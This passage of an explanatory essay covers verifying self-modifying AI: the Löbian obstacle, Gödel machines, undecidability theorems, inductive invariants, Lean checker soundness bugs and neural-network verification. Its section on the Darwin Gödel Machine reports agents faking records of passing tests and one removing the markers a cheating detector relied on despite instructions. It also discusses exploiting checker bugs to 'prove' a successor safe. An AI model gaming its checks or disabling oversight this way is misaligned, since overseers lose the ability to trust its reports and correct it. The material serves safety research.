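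Fallenstein later removed the false belief from the upward chain. Fallenstein and Soares use an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, each with a limited trust principle for the next. The principle covers claims that a computer-checkable condition will hold at every time, such as the condition that the AI has not yet destroyed the world. Many safety claims have this form, and an agent could keep justifying rewrites indefinitely. Their example assumes that a computer could in principle calculate how the environment behaves, and they still considered the general problem unsolved.

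A remedy can also give an agent too much trust in its later self. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Its goal is achieved either way, so waiting is acceptable. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

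Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it cannot prove that its later self is reliable, so it presses the button at once. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must allow justified trust without allowing endless delay.

Other researchers have changed the logic. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) works with what an agent may assert rather than what is true, and does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not. A theory can then verify its own soundness in that limited sense. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two that remain consistent. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science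 use one of the standard logics, so the difficulty extends beyond MIRI's design.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Jacob Steinhardt, who proposed the martingale method, doubted that an AI would need to solve Löb's problem to show that its successor is safe. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without solving it, and software engineers routinely prove facts about programs. Steinhardt argued that an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse. For example, it could group possible states of the world into a finite number of classes, list every possible transition between them, and check that none leads to a bad outcome.

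This works if the successor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to check directly. But the Löbian obstacle concerns a successor that itself searches for proofs and uses them to decide on further rewrites. Paul Christiano, who had worked on a probabilistic alternative, replied to Steinhardt that Gödel's argument rules out the desired proofs about such programs. He accepted that people manage to trust their own reasoning, but said nobody had a formal account of how. An AI that relied on the same informal judgement might work well, but it would not provide the near-certainty that Yudkowsky wanted from proof.

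An agent could instead use probabilities, judging that its successor's conclusions are very likely true without proving them. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and colleagues suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses a different method, which would estimate quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such a method might be able to trust itself, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but nobody has yet worked it out in enough detail to check.

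Even MIRI did not expect real AI systems to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that do so in their 2015 paper because proof was the best available formal model of how an agent could reason abstractly about a smarter successor. The usual alternative, in which an agent calculates the expected result of each action, ignores the limits on what the agent can predict.

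Abram Demski still works on tiling but has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks that probabilistic results may be strong enough, and that they need fewer suspicious-looking devices than logical ones. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a separate proof for every action.

The probabilistic results have their own limits. In the reflective oracles framework, agents can form consistent beliefs about themselves, but only because they can look up the result of any computation, including their own. A parent with that power could foresee everything its successor would do, which removes the hard part of the problem. Logical induction, a later framework, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Researchers have a limited tiling result for agents based on it. Demski hopes to improve on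 that result, but expects it to be a long time before such theorems can guide the design of real systems.

### Keeping the checker fixed

An AI doesn't have to prove that its proof checker is sound if people decide to trust the checker and don't let the AI replace it. Weaver suggests a version in which the successor may only search for proofs, and the original agent checks them and decides what to do. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

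Amin built a small system along these lines and describes it in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and users can change how it works while it is running. Each proposed change must come with a proof in Lean that programs which worked before will still give the same results. A person, a language model or a search program can propose changes, because only Lean's kernel needs to be trustworthy.

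In Amin's example, someone proposes that a number should multiply the numbers written after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The system accepts this because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a proposal to double every numerical result because no valid proof could accompany it. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a checker one level up approves. Amin lists the theory of such repeated changes as an open question.

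Amin's system shows that software can preserve an exactly defined property through a series of changes to itself. But the property is that old programs keep working, and the proof does not show that the new behaviour is desirable. The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because the kernel stays in the trusted base at every level, which leaves the final judgement about the kernel to people.

A commenter on Demski's call for collaborators likewise preferred research on AI systems whose top level stays fixed while the rest becomes very capable. Demski replied that when nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, developers cannot rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Keeping the top level fixed would not prevent such an agent's goals from changing.

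### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function that measures success, such as expected future reward.

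The proof searcher tests pairs of possible rewrites and proofs. It searches for a proof that making the rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that such a rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. A machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that changing now is better than continuing to search. This is a strong guarantee about usefulness, but as with Yudkowsky's example of a reward-maximising AI, it is only as good as the utility function.

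Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. He did not think this should worry anyone, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people, including engineers who improve AI systems, often adopt useful changes based on experiments rather than proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. To approve a successor that uses the same theory, the machine would have to prove the theory consistent, which it cannot do. It may even be unable to prove that any rewrite is better than no rewrite, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the unchanged machine might then accept a bogus proof that happened to lead to the best possible action, which no rewrite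 could improve on.

### Replacing proof with tests

Researchers found no practical way to build a Gödel machine until language models could write and edit code, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The systems that followed mostly dropped the requirement for proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to such a system is beneficial. Even a change that seems obviously useful, such as adding a tool for running tests, could confuse a model that had not learned to use the tool.

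Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model surrounded by Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent then changes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring.
2. The agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature, and edits its code to add it.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
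4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best one.

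The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent. Two versions in the best agent's ancestry had scored worse than their parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

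The tests are much too small to support the low failure rates in the compounding argument. Even the most promising agents attempted only 200 SWE-bench tasks, which measure programming skill rather than goals. By the 3/n rule, 200 tasks without any harmful behaviour would show only that the rate of such behaviour was probably below 1.5 per cent.

### How the system defeated its own checks

The agents sometimes gamed their measures. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that wrote a false record of passing software tests it had never run. The record then became part of the agent's input, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

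Zhang and colleagues tried to make the system correct this fault. They added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented results from its output.

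Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it did so without solving the problem. It removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The developers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible. They noticed the change because the system keeps a record of every modification.

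The agent may not have set out to cheat. A comment in its edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a more structured format, which a programmer might make innocently. The result would be the same either way, because the system rewards a high score whatever the reason for it.

The experiment is weak evidence about goal drift, the gradual loss of an AI's original goals. The language model never changed, so the experiment could not show whether a system's goals survive changes to its own weights. The archive and the method of selecting agents were also fixed. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour, but warned that if tests leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make misaligned behaviour worse with each generation.

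The experiment shows that a self-modifying system can disable a check meant to correct it. Correcting the system then depends on people reading the record of changes, which is harder when there are more changes or they are more difficult to understand.

Later systems leave fewer parts fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. To approximate Schmidhuber's ideal, it judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. This may help it find changes that improve performance later, but it still depends on a measure of performance.

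Requiring proof would not by itself have prevented the removal of the markers. A Gödel machine that used the same score as its utility function might have proved that removing them was an improvement. The developers had only told the agent in words to leave the markers alone, and to block the edit they would have had to include that requirement in the formal specification.

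## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

Löb's theorem limits what an AI can prove about its own reasoning. Some researchers conclude more broadly from the theory of computation that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that can run any program and rewrite itself. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that an AI's generality and the safety that an algorithm can certify "cannot be jointly maximised".

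### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A theorem that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 states that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program D could, somebody could write another program that runs D on its own code, then runs forever if D predicts that it will stop and stops if D predicts that it won't. D would be wrong either way. A question like this, which no single program answers correctly in every case, is called undecidable.

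In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Take any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. (Questions about the code itself, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, are outside the theorem.)

To prove that safety is undecidable, we can call a program safe if it never unlocks a certain vault. A program that runs forever and does nothing is therefore safe. Let U be a program that unlocks the vault, and suppose a checker C could decide safety for every program.

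1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program N. It first runs M on w, without any outside effects. If M stops, N then does what U does.
3. If M never stops, N never gets past the first stage, so N is safe. If M stops, N unlocks the vault.
4. So C's verdict on N reveals whether M stops on w.

C would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any other property if U is chosen to differ from the do-nothing program in that property.

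It can be hard to tell whether even a short, readable program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled by November 2026. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test would catch the program if it were unsafe.

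### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the change preserves its safety status, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of keeping the same safety status. The conditions ensure that some programs have this property and others lack it.

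The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's further inference that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. Suppose "safe" means always giving an answer, and the rule turns every program into one that never answers. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, but the successor is always unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is correct. The question was undecidable only because the current program was not known to be safe.

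The inference is correct for other rules. Suppose the successor searches the current program's answers for a 1, and answers only if it finds one. Even if the current program always answers, telling whether a 1 ever appears is as hard as the halting problem.

An algorithm can certify lasting safety for some systems whose behaviour keeps changing, which refutes the further claim that it can do so only once the behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose each successor begins by running the current program on the input 0. If that run returns 0 or never finishes, the successor never returns an answer to any input. Otherwise, the successor returns the current program's answer to each input, plus 1. This rule also meets the theorem's conditions. If the first program returns 1 for every input, its successors return 2, 3, 4 and so on. The behaviour changes every time, but a one-line induction proves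 that every version returns an answer for every input.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor that can judge everything a general AI might do must be just as general. If it also rewrites itself, nobody has a general method for certifying that it will stay reliable. A second supervisor would have the same problem, so any finite chain of supervisors has an uncertified system at the top.

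This argument assumes that a supervisor must work out for itself what the system below it will do. If that system supplies proofs, a proof checker only has to check them. The checker always finishes, and people can keep its code fixed, so it can supervise a far more capable system.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems states that for any verifier that observes a system's behaviour in a limited number of cases, there is a system that behaves well in those cases and badly in others. This is a sound warning about testing, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code. For example, the proof about the lift controller covered every cycle without observing any of them.

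### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can determine, for every AI, whether it is aligned. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties, joined by operations that provably preserve those properties. Engineers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way.

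They also want every system to be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network is, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input has L bits, somebody could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" program check each output. This makes it decidable whether the network always satisfies the judge, but the check is impractical because even a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

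Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method: run the judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. Every output then passes the judge, whatever the network does. The hard part is writing the judge, which again requires specifying friendliness.

The guarantee can fail when an agent runs a language model in a loop. Even if the model always finishes its answer, the agent can keep calling it without limit and may never stop, and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent to stop. They acknowledge that stopping does not make an AI aligned, since it only makes alignment a question that an algorithm could answer.

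Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as the parts of a computer and the connections between them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof also starts from the halting problem:

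1. For any program M, write a first-order statement that describes a complete run of M, from its start until it stops.
2. If M stops, the run is finite, so some finite structure fits the description. If M never stops, none does.
3. So "there is no such run" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never stops.
4. An algorithm that listed all such truths would eventually confirm that M never stops, if that is the case. Running M would confirm the opposite. Together they would solve the halting problem.

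*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem and shows that it holds even for statements that use just one relation between pairs of objects.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that somebody could in principle check any one finite machine. But a self-modifying AI might turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, and a guarantee would have to cover them all, since we learn nothing about one machine by checking another. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every statement about all finite structures, but many particular statements of this kind are easy to prove. The lift theorem is one, since its conclusion follows from its premises in structures of any size.

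Running time is a more serious problem for Melo and colleagues. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some of them. The difficult program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached before the T steps run out is wrong. A computer with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, and in the worst case a perfect checker needs about that many steps.

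Such cases seem to be rare among randomly generated programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones, though the count leaves out programs whose safety the experiment could not settle. But an AI trying to get a harmful program past a checker would not choose one at random.

### Proving one program safe

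These theorems rule out a single procedure that judges every program correctly, but they do not stop engineers from choosing one program and proving it safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, compare this with mathematics, where no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but mathematicians still prove theorems. Yudkowsky similarly said that engineers can choose bridges they understand.

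The symbols in Kang and Kim's title stand for two kinds of claim. The first is that a program is safe, which covers all inputs and all steps, so no number of successful tests can establish it. The second is that the program has a safety proof, and finding one proof is enough to establish that. The search for a proof may fail, though, and there is no rule for when to give up. Some safe programs have no safety proof in a given set of axioms. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to build a system so that it has a proof from the start, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

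A finite proof can cover an endless run by means of an inductive invariant. This is a property of the system's state that meets three conditions, which *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (2019) calls initiation, consecution and safety:

- It is true at the start.
- If it is true before a step, it is true after the step.
- Whenever it is true, the system is safe.

Take a counter that starts at 0. At each step, an AI that nobody trusts chooses whether to add 2 or subtract 2. The specification is that the counter never equals 7. There are about 10³⁰ different ways to make the first 100 choices, so testing them all is hopeless. But "the counter is even" is an inductive invariant:

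1. The counter starts at 0, which is even.
2. If x is even, then x + 2 and x − 2 are both even.
3. The number 7 is odd, so an even counter is not at 7.

Induction shows that the counter is even after every step, so it never equals 7 whatever the AI chooses, and proving this does not require predicting those choices.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. "The counter is not 7" is true at every step, but it fails the second condition because adding 2 to a counter at 5 makes it 7. The proof needs the stronger fact that the counter can never be at 5. Kang and Kim note that engineers prove real software correct in the same way.

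### Changes that keep the invariant

The method also works for a system that changes its own rules. Suppose the AI can propose new rules for moving the counter, and a fixed checker accepts a rule only if it comes with a proof that the rule keeps the counter even.

| Proposed rule | Would the counter avoid 7? | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move by 4 | Yes | Accept |
| Move by 3 | Not always | Reject |
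| Move by 1, but jump over 7 | Yes | Reject |
| Move by 2, but go to 7 if Goldbach's conjecture turns out to be false | Only if the conjecture is true | Reject |

The counter is even when each new rule takes over, and each accepted rule keeps it even, so it never reaches 7, no matter how many times the rule changes. The checker keeps the system safe but also rejects some good changes, such as the third rule, which would have been safe but breaks the invariant.

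This guarantee holds in the model. In a real machine, the invariant would also have to include the condition that no step alters the checker, and the trusted base would include the checker, the hardware and the description of the machine. Löb's theorem does not rule out this guarantee, because the checker stays fixed.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that never accepts a bad update must reject this one and so miss an improvement. Making the gate's decisions partly random does not help.

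A gate could instead measure performance within a time limit, and it could determine that score exactly. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises with each update while true performance falls.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares gates that require proof with gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from their features. In one example, the chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to no more than 1 over a million changes. If safe and unsafe changes look fairly similar, the best classifier that meets this limit would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes. A gate that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000 and never accept an unsafe one. The size of this advantage depends on how many changes anybody can prove safe.

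### What first-order logic can and cannot express

The three conditions for an invariant are usually easy to write in first-order logic, because each is about a single state or a single step. The conclusion, that the system is safe after any finite number of steps, is harder to express.

First-order logic cannot single out the ordinary whole numbers. We can take any first-order axioms that are true of them and add a name c, along with the endless list of axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and we can always satisfy those by letting c be a large enough ordinary number. So there is no contradiction, and by Gödel's completeness theorem some structure satisfies both the original axioms and the new ones. That structure contains a "number" greater than every ordinary one.

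The same argument shows that no first-order formula means "the system can reach this state after finitely many steps" in general. If one did, we could add a state that satisfies the formula, and axioms that the system cannot reach it in 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on. This would again be consistent, so some structure would contain a state that satisfies the formula but cannot be reached in finitely many steps.

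This does little to weaken a successful proof, because a theorem that covers the extra "numbers" also covers the ordinary ones. The drawback is that some true statements have no proof. In some programs, the invariant also has to express reachability, for example that every item in a list can be reached by following links from the first. *Simulating reachability using first-order logic* (2009) notes that first-order provers cannot handle such formulas directly and develops first-order substitutes.

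Gumbau Mezquita presents these limits as a dilemma. First-order logic has a complete proof system but "does not contain PA", or Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Second-order logic can describe the numbers exactly but has no complete proof system. The claim about PA is mistaken, because Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory. It has a few axioms about 0, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property that a first-order formula can express. Still, logic without axioms does not prove the facts of arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic does not single out the ordinary numbers.

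Peano arithmetic can also encode a whole run of a program as one number, so it can express the claim that a program is safe after any number of steps. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does apply to Peano arithmetic, so some safe programs have no safety proof in it. But engineers need a proof only for the design they choose, and the proof about the counter can easily be carried out in Peano arithmetic.

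### The price in capability

Requiring a proof of safety will always exclude some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that for any sound set of rules, there is a safe program, about as long as the rules, that they cannot certify. The program searches for a proof that the rules certify it and does something harmful if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify it, because it would then find the proof and do harm, so it searches forever and remains safe. This program is useless, so the theorem does not show that requiring proof would exclude many useful ones.

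In practice, a gate only has to accept the programs people need and refuse all the dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system by admitting only extensions it can prove safe. It also rejects some safe extensions, but programmers can write theirs in a form it can verify.

Crude rules can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "no forbidden operation anywhere in the program" on every possible machine of a few small sizes. The rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More detailed proofs would show that more of the machines are safe, but would take more work.

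Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem about self-modification does not apply if designers allow only a restricted set of changes, and that a system could attach a proof to each action. Requiring these proofs would slow the system down and prevent it from taking any safe action whose proof is too long to find or check. This could be a serious drawback for an AI that has to respond quickly to new situations.

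How restrictive a proof requirement is also depends on what must be proved. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through changes that nobody had proved useful, and a rule requiring only proof of safety could have allowed them. But an AI that does nothing breaks no prohibition, and a friendly AI must also help people. To prove that it eventually answers a request, for example, engineers need a different kind of argument, such as showing that the number of remaining tasks falls at every step and cannot go below zero. Pérez-Acle shows that such duties are harder to check than prohibitions. An observer can see an AI break a prohibition, but no amount of waiting can show that it will never answer a request.

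## Whether proofs can be found and trusted for trained models

A rule that allows only changes with a proof of safety works only if proofs that pass the checker are reliable and somebody can find proofs about the systems people want to use. Engineers have long experience with the first condition in ordinary software. The second is hardest to meet for neural networks, which get their behaviour from training instead of a design.

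### What a checked proof takes on trust

Proof checkers are good at catching mistakes in human reasoning. A checker would have rejected the faulty step in the proof of the 2007 signature scheme that MIRI attributes to Boldyreva and colleagues.

The checker cannot vouch for its own surroundings, though. *Trust*, a chapter in a guide to Lean's proof checking, lists what people rely on when they prove a program correct in Lean and then run it:

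- Lean's logic is sound.
- The checker follows the rules of that logic.
- Two compilers preserve the program's meaning, one turning Lean code into C and the other turning C into machine instructions.
- Any faster replacements that programmers have written for Lean functions behave exactly like the originals.
- The hardware and operating system work properly, both when the checker runs and when the program runs.

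The software that found the proof is not on the list, because the checker tests whatever it produces.

### The seL4 kernel

The operating-system core seL4, which withstood the American programme's attacks, shows how much work this kind of assurance takes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language written directly for the processor. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools, and most of that time went into the proof.

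The theorem is that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. The proof described in *seL4* assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the compiler no longer has to be trusted for some types of processor, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled program matches the C code.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. In that time, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code or assumption, including the boot code and the hardware assumptions. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is persuasive because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel. The developers still run hundreds of tests after every change, partly to check that the specification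 describes what they wanted.

Changing a verified system can require a lot of new proof work. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of seL4's code but took about a person-year of extra proof work, because facts that the rest of the proof depended on no longer held. A self-modifying AI could not do that much work for each of a billion rewrites.

### Bugs at the edges of a proof

Other verified systems have had bugs outside the proved part. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Each came from a false assumption that the verified code relied on.

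*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, places the bugs where verified and unverified parts meet. The operating system might handle messages differently from how the proof assumes, someone might run the verification tool incorrectly, or the specification might guarantee too little. For example, a payment system's specification might guarantee that every request goes through but not that it goes through only once. A customer who resends a request after losing the reply could then be charged twice, and the theorem would still hold.

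The Lean version of zlib, which an AI wrote and proved correct, had both kinds of weakness. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a discussion bumbledraven started, quotes the tester's conclusion that two bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

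### When the checker is wrong

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger an obscure bug in the checker, but an AI rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to look for such a bug.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the two checkers had different bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda inspected that part but failed to check a name inside it, and the proof put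 the wrong name there.

The developers produced a fix within an hour of the report, and nanoda's developer had fixed the other bug a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for these definitions came from the kernel. Lean's catalogue of checkers describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

A bug like this can make a checker accept a contradiction. An AI could then use that contradiction to "prove" any statement, including that its next version is safe.

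More faults came to light over the next few weeks. The August release notes from Lean (2026) describe these:

| Fault | Where it was | Did other checkers help? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Kernel | Nanoda accepted the false proof too, but the developers believe lean4lean did not have the bug |
| The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Kernel | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
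| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free | Runtime | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |
| Old versions of a library for large numbers made rare errors | Arithmetic library | Checkers that don't use the library would catch the results |

OpenAI's internal models produced exploits for the first two.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in Lean's kernel. To save time, a Lean proof can use compiled code for a calculation, but then the compiler and its libraries must also be trusted. A cautious reader can spot such a proof because the calculation appears in its list of axioms.

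Proof systems other than Lean have similar problems. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by specialists in formal methods, notes that the developers of one such system, Agda, had recorded 83 issues under the label for proofs of a contradiction, nine of which were still open.

Using several checkers helps, because a false proof has to get past all of them. According to Lean's instructions for one such arrangement, it is enough for either the official kernel or nanoda to be correct.

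Even if both checkers have bugs, an honest mistake is unlikely to get through, because it would have to trigger both by chance. But an attacker can trigger both on purpose, even if the bugs are unrelated, and Lean (2026) warned in its July release notes that the kernel bug made this possible.

Lean now comes with five checkers, including two that its developers describe as verified. Carneiro (2025) reports in *Lean4Lean* that work on verifying a Lean checker had already uncovered one bug that could have let through a false proof. Verification can show that a checker follows Lean's rules, but if Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove that it is, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

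### The computer that runs the checker

A checked proof is also no more reliable than the computer that checked it. Suppose checking a proof takes an hour on a randomly chosen machine in Google's data centres. The chance that silent corruption affects the check is about 0.001 (the chance that the chip is defective) × 0.00082 (the chance that a defective chip makes an error in that hour), or 8 × 10⁻⁷. Most errors would probably make the checker crash or reject a good proof, so the chance that it accepts a bad proof is smaller.

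Over a billion rewrites, however, errors would affect about 820 checks. If a second machine repeats each check, the chance that both runs go wrong is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ per rewrite, or less than one in 1,000 over the whole series. The second machine should preferably have a different type of processor, so that the two runs don't share a defect or a design fault.

Anyone who relied on a billion proofs would therefore still need the redundancy that makes hardware reliable.

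### Finding limits on what a network can output

A neural network repeatedly takes weighted sums of numbers and applies a simple function to the results. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A typical verification task is to prove that the output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. There are far too many inputs to test, so verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on the numbers in each layer from limits on the layer before.

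Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The two differences are opposites, so at most one is positive. The output is simply the distance between x₁ and x₂, which never exceeds 1. The simplest form of bound propagation tracks only the range of each number:

1. Each difference is between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, each term is between 0 and 1.
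3. The sum is therefore between 0 and 2.

This answer is correct but loose. The method doesn't track that the two terms depend on the same inputs, so step 3 allows both to be 1 at once, which is impossible.

The slack can grow with every layer. Suppose the output feeds both inputs of a second copy of this network. The inputs are now equal, so the true output is 0. But the method uses only the fact that each input is between 0 and 2, so it gives a limit of 4. Each further copy doubles the limit, so after ten copies it is 1,024, although the true output is still 0.

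Better methods keep track of how the numbers are related. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives an upper limit of

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, leaving the exact answer.

Verifiers can also split a problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. Otherwise, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. This works well for a few splits, but each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. The best tools combine linear limits with careful splitting.

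### What the best tools can verify

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part in 2025, and the main track had 16 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 11 teams and 24 sets a year later. The problems included:

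| Network | Parameters | Property to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified model of a drone | 275 | The drone is stable within a certain region |
| Collision-avoidance systems for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten set rules |
| Image classifiers built as small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The answer stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| A large image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | The answer survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

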